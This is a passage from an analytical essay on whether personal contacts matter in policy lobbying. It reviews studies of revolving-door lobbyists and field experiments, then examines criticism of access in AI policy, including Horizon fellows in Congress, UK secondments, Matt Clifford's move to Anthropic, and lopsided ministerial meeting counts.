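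When a senator leaves office, lobbyists who used to work for that senator lose a contact but keep their policy knowledge. The revenue these lobbyists generated fell by an average of 24% after the senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The effect was weaker for lobbyists who had worked for House members.

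This design compares the same lobbyists before and after, so differences in ability between lobbyists can't explain the drop. But it can't fully separate contacts from knowledge, because a former aide also knows how one particular senator thinks, and that knowledge loses its value on the same day as the contact does.

Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) that lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew to new subjects. The researchers counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns. If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, a health specialist should keep lobbying about health when a politician he knows moves to a defence committee.

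Expertise had some value too. Even politicians of the opposite party seemed to listen to one group of specialists. But lobbyists earned extra money for connections more consistently than for expertise. Donations are an imperfect sign of a relationship, since a lobbyist can give money to a politician who barely knows him.

Joshua McCrain later extended this work in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018). He counted former staffers' ties to other staff, not just to the member they had worked for. An increase of one standard deviation in staff ties was associated with 18% more revenue in the first year as a lobbyist. This supports the career guides' advice to get to know staffers, although sociable people may both form more ties and be better at finding clients.

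All three papers bear on the claim that contacts help a career, and all measure pay (the 2014 paper also measures which subjects lobbyists work on). They don't show that clients got the laws they wanted. The lobbyists in the first paper had unusually strong contacts because they had worked in the politician's own office, so thirty coffee chats might be worth much less.

### What happens when lobbyists approach legislators at random

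Field experiments come closer to testing whether contacts help a proposal become policy. Researchers choose at random which legislators a lobbyist will approach, so any later difference between those legislators and the rest is probably due to the lobbying.

Christian Grose, Pamela Lopez, Sara Sadhwani and Antoine Yoshinaka used this method in *Social Lobbying* (2022). They compared state legislators whom a lobbyist met socially with others whom the lobbyist met in their offices or didn't approach. Social meetings did more to win public support for the group's policy. This is the best experimental evidence for the value Moss places on lunches, but the study measured only stated support for one group's policy. A legislator who enjoyed the lobbyist's company may endorse a policy publicly because refusing would be awkward, then do nothing more for it.

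Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found much less in *The Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four field experiments in two state legislatures. Interest groups lobbied randomly chosen legislators about their bills, and the researchers found no effect that they could distinguish from chance on how those legislators voted or what else they did about the legislation. State legislatures are small, so the experiments could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, which is enough to decide a close vote. The results are still evidence against the idea that meeting a lobbyist usually changes a legislator's mind.

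Constituents can sometimes change how legislators vote. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support it by about 12 percentage points. The callers had no relationship with the legislators and probably knew less about the subject than a lobbyist would, but they could vote in the legislators' districts, which gave the legislators an obvious reason to listen. This fits the ME campaigner's complaint that Moss underrated public pressure.

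### Where the results agree and clash

Contacts seem to matter more for reaching people who have more power and less time. This is the most likely reason that clients pay so much for lobbyists who know a senator, even though ControlAI's record shows that a stranger can get a meeting by sending several emails. Lobbyists lost the most income when they lost their connection to a powerful senator, and ControlAI reached dozens of backbenchers but almost no ministers.

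The pay studies are also compatible with the experiments that found no effect. Clients may be wasting their money, or a long relationship may achieve things that one meeting can't, such as early news of a bill or a change of wording before a vote. Researchers can randomly assign meetings, but not five years of working for a senator. The career guides make their strongest claims about how long relationships affect officials' decisions, which no study here measures. None of the studies tests whether contacts help officials get things done inside government, either.

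The experiments by Grose and colleagues and by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer are harder to reconcile. They involved different groups and different bills, and lobbying may work only on some issues. People may also be easier to persuade away from their desks. Or the results could differ because of what the researchers measured, since it is easier for a legislator to express support than to change a vote. If that is the reason, ControlAI's 125 signatures are the kind of result that lobbying produces most easily.

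## Cases in which access drew criticism, and the replies

Most critics of policy networking assume that it works and object to who benefits. Since 2023, journalists and campaigners have reported several cases in AI policy. They have documented access well but had much more trouble showing that it changed a decision.

### Who pays for Horizon's fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority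 leader's work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies the new laws would regulate. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were more worried that Congress would spend the little time it gives technology on threats to human survival, and neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI already causes.

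The conflict-of-interest charge is weaker than the list of ties suggests. Open Philanthropy said its OpenAI grant was for safety work, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The two companies also disagreed about licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed because it "looks like picking winners". None of this answers the worry about attention, since a donor who sincerely believes that AI could end humanity has as much reason to shape the agenda as one who wants to make money.

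Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, people who leave a technical job for an AI policy fellowship probably worry more about AI than the average staffer does. Offices choose their own fellows from a group Horizon has already selected.

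Zwetsloot also said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows. This is a good argument for having fellows, but it doesn't settle who should pay them.

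Politico found that two fellows had attended a closed Senate forum on AI and that Open Philanthropy had said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, but it didn't identify a decision that a fellow had changed. Heinrich's office said the senator decides his own policy. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science. Lazzaro nonetheless told Fortune's readers that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

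In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had researched the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

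The Banks bill is the strongest evidence of influence that either outlet presented, but it is weak. National security hawks want export controls too, so a Republican senator had his own reasons to propose the bill. The Examiner also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source told it that some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

The offices' denials don't prove much either, because no senator wants to say that someone on a donor's payroll wrote his bill. Horizon's funders presumably expect the fellows to make some difference, but a fellow could do that by making a bill work better without changing its aim. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from steering. Someone could compare bills from offices that got a fellow with bills from similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Horizon may now have placed enough fellows for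 this comparison.

### Secondments and jobs at AI companies

Tom Westgarth's 11 months in Whitehall also drew criticism. His employer, the Tony Blair Institute, which is the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for him to work at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government merged DSIT with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Shone reported that Westgarth had described himself on LinkedIn as playing a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which would have meant helping to choose its goals (*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, 2026). But the profile, as openDemocracy (2026) quotes it, says that he advised on "delivering" the plan. That matches his own account of struggling to get goals that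 ministers had already accepted through the department.

The official in Shone's headline is Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's AI incubator. Shone reported that the Tony Blair Institute hired her and then seconded her straight back to her old job, a possible way to avoid the rules that stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. Gilbert replied that the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research institute in Oxford, had seconded her briefly to hand over to an interim replacement. The Tony Blair Institute said she had agreed to help transfer her team into DSIT. OpenUK's biography, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, names the Ellison Institute as her employer, with one day a week at the Tony Blair Institute and one at DSIT, which supports her account of who employed her.

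Handing over a team is a sensible reason to bring someone back for four months, and openDemocracy doesn't show that she used the time to help either institute. But the loophole is real, because a ban on lobbying former colleagues does little if the person is working beside them again. The government said that it made "no apologies" for bringing in outside expertise and that the usual ethics rules applied to every secondee.

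Another openDemocracy example is Faculty, a British AI company that lent a staffer to Peter Kyle for one day a week over two months during the 2024 election campaign. Labour valued this at £36,000. Kyle then became technology secretary, and Faculty later seconded someone to his department and won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million. Those contracts came from the education and housing departments, however, so the sequence alone is weak evidence that the secondments helped Faculty win them.

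AI companies have also hired former senior government figures. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* lists former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic and Microsoft; his former chief of staff Liam Booth-Smith, at Anthropic; and former chancellor George Osborne, at OpenAI. Sunak and Booth-Smith received two-year lobbying bans. City AM argues that companies want such people for their understanding of government as much as for their contacts. A lobbying ban doesn't stop someone who knows what worries civil servants from telling a company how to word its proposal, because that requires no contact with ministers.

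Bans on less prominent officials have a similar weakness. When DSIT's head of AI incubation left to join the Tony Blair Institute in 2026, the department barred him from lobbying the government for a year (DSIT, 2026). But it let him contact the department to build and maintain "day-to-day relationships". According to the career guides, influence comes from those relationships.

Matt Clifford's case tested the rules further. Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed conditions under which he could remain chair, as science minister McDonald (2026) later told MPs. Anthropic announced his appointment on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science,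 Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign.

Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out, and Stan (*Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026) notes that the same facts fit both accounts. Darling (*Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, 2026) objects that British startups now have to compete with a lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. Officials had privately approved an arrangement that lasted less than a week once it became public, but none of this shows that Clifford gave Anthropic anything improper.

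People also move from AI companies into government. Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* reports that Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, joined the AI Security Institute in 2023 and later became the prime minister's AI adviser. A government that refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company would have far fewer people who know how these companies work.

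### Who gets to meet ministers

Campaigners have counted meetings in several ways, and industry had far more each time. The most lopsided count concerns AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants large data centres. Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026) reports that ministers and top officials working on the policy met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental groups between July 2024 and June 2026. The campaigners had to file 40 freedom of information requests to get these figures. The government said it welcomed the views of environmental groups. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) also criticises the government for going ahead with the zones without a national public consultation.

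Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that ministers and senior civil servants met technology executives and lobbyists about six times a week in Labour's first six months. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* puts the total at 161 meetings. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) measured growth over three years, starting from 42 lobbying engagements in Westminster and Scotland. The starting point was low because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, and ministers had much more reason to discuss AI afterwards.

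Businesses dominate meetings on other subjects too. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) studied six departments and found that businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and officials. Civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%.

Official meeting records show how much such ratios depend on the counting rules. The first seven meetings that DSIT (2026) lists for Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, in October 2025 were with five companies, a regulator and a group that encourages girls into science. Only two entries mention AI: a meeting with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and one with Universal Music about AI and copyright. A count of industry voices would group these two companies together, although record companies and AI developers want opposite things from copyright law.

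Roundtables are even harder to count. In May 2025, DSIT recorded a single discussion of AI and jobs between Kyle and 11 organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress, the British Academy and the Tony Blair Institute. A researcher could count it as one meeting or eleven. She would also have to decide whether the Tony Blair Institute is a tech firm, as openDemocracy calls it, or a think tank, as most people would call it.

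The returns also give only a one-line purpose for each meeting, with no record of what anyone asked for. DSIT published special advisers' meetings only when they were with senior media figures, so a company could talk to the minister's closest aide every week without appearing in the returns. Westgarth's point about how much one WhatsApp message from a special adviser can do suggests this gap is serious.

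Kyle argues that ministers unlock innovation and deliver value for the public by meeting technology companies. This is partly right. A government that wants data centres has to talk to the companies that would build and power them, and no sensible minister would aim for equal numbers. In the Lords, Baroness Jones called it "as unfair as it is unfounded" to say that the government listens only to big tech. When an MP asked whether AI companies had lobbied about the content or timing of an AI bill, the minister didn't answer the question and said instead that the government engaged with companies, academics and civil society groups (UK Parliament published the reply in January 2026).

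None of these counts is evidence that a meeting led a minister to change a policy. But the imbalance is still damaging for the growth zones, because people who live near a planned data centre know things about local water, noise and power that a developer has little reason to mention. Spotlight on Corruption says the few meetings with civil society took place days before the launch, too late to use anything the groups said.

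### Whether access makes advisers less candid

Advocates of blunt campaigning complain that people with access often waste it. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture and have long been involved with ControlAI, made this argument in *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023). They describe people who want AI development to stop but ask for something milder because they think a stop is politically impossible. These people keep their real view quiet because they expect to lose credibility if they state it. Leahy and Alfour call this lying if it predictably leaves listeners believing something false. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes the related complaint that funders avoid paying for public campaigns because they fear losing influence with AI companies.

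The people Leahy and Alfour criticise assume that officials stop listening to anyone who says something extreme. The signatures ControlAI collected for its extinction statement are good evidence against this, at least for ordinary legislators. If officials tolerate bluntness, advocates are wrong to soften their message, but they also don't need to soften it to get access. Ministers may be less tolerant, since they would have to act on what they heard, and ControlAI has met too few of them to find out.

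The complaint also depends on how many advisers soften their views. Leahy and Alfour say that too many people have admitted it to them, but nobody has a reliable count, and people who hide their opinions are unlikely to reveal them in a survey. Advisers do have an incentive to soften their views, since an outsider who is indiscreet can lose a relationship, but they can keep a conversation private and still be frank in it.

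Finally, Leahy and Alfour's charge requires that officials come away misinformed. If a staffer asks how to word a rule on reporting AI accidents, an adviser can honestly help without mentioning that she would rather ban superintelligence. But if he then asks how dangerous she thinks AI is, and she plays down the danger to seem sensible, he may drop a stronger measure because of her answer. The charge fits that answer well, but it is too harsh on the drafting help, where not raising her own view is ordinary professional restraint.

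There are also good reasons for discretion. It let Senator Corker's office tell Todd Moss and Ben Leo frankly what was wrong with their plan. 80,000 Hours also warns that advocates can do harm by politicising AI safety. If voters come to see it as one party's cause, the other party has a reason to oppose it and to stop listening to advisers, even those who had no part in the campaign. ControlAI has so far avoided this in Britain by winning support across parties, but its success is less reassuring about Washington, where party ties matter more.

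Outsiders can't correct private advice, even when it is frank. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Politico reports that he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final, which is a normal reason for keeping a document private, and Alstott testified publicly about AI risks that September. But Raji, who thinks licensing would protect the largest companies, couldn't rebut a plan she hadn't seen. Staffers in dozens of offices may have heard the case for licensing months before the case against it.

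### Safeguards

Disclosure of funders is the easiest remedy, since a staffer who knows who funds a fellow can decide whether to discount the fellow's advice. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wants full disclosure of where fellows come from. Horizon already names its fellows and their hosts on its website, which is how Politico traced many of them. Its funding was less clear. Zwetsloot didn't say what share still came from Open Philanthropy, and the Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

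Stretton would go further and bar fellows from issues on which their funder has specific policy interests. A strict version of this rule would stop a fellow funded by an AI safety donor from working on AI at all, and her office would probably rely more on lobbyists. A narrower rule could bar fellows only from working on provisions that would benefit a company in which their funder holds shares. Congress could also remove the problem by paying for its own experts, but it has shown little interest in doing so since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

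In Britain, the Clifford case has already led to tighter conditions. He agreed to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and McDonald's letter bars new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic during that time. ARIA must also report to the department every fortnight on how it uses the safeguards. McDonald has asked officials to review how the new department handles conflicts of interest. Officials could start by publishing the conditions on the day an appointment becomes public, so that MPs can judge them before the person starts work. The rules could also treat a secondment back into government as a new appointment with its own conditions, which would close the gap that Gilbert's case exposed.

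Meeting registers would be more useful if they covered special advisers and more of the officials who prepare decisions. Departments could also publish secondments there. None of the six departments that Spotlight on Corruption studied routinely publishes them. Longer registers would take up officials' time and might push some conversations onto private phones. Even so, Britain's rules are stronger than those of the US Congress, whose members have no general duty to publish whom they meet.

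Registers record who met whom, but not whether the advice was good. Advisers would have to publish their analysis for others to judge that. If Moss published his private memos with the recipients' names, officials could no longer take credit for the ideas. He could still publish the evidence and reasoning without naming the recipients, which would let specialists find mistakes and officials keep the credit.
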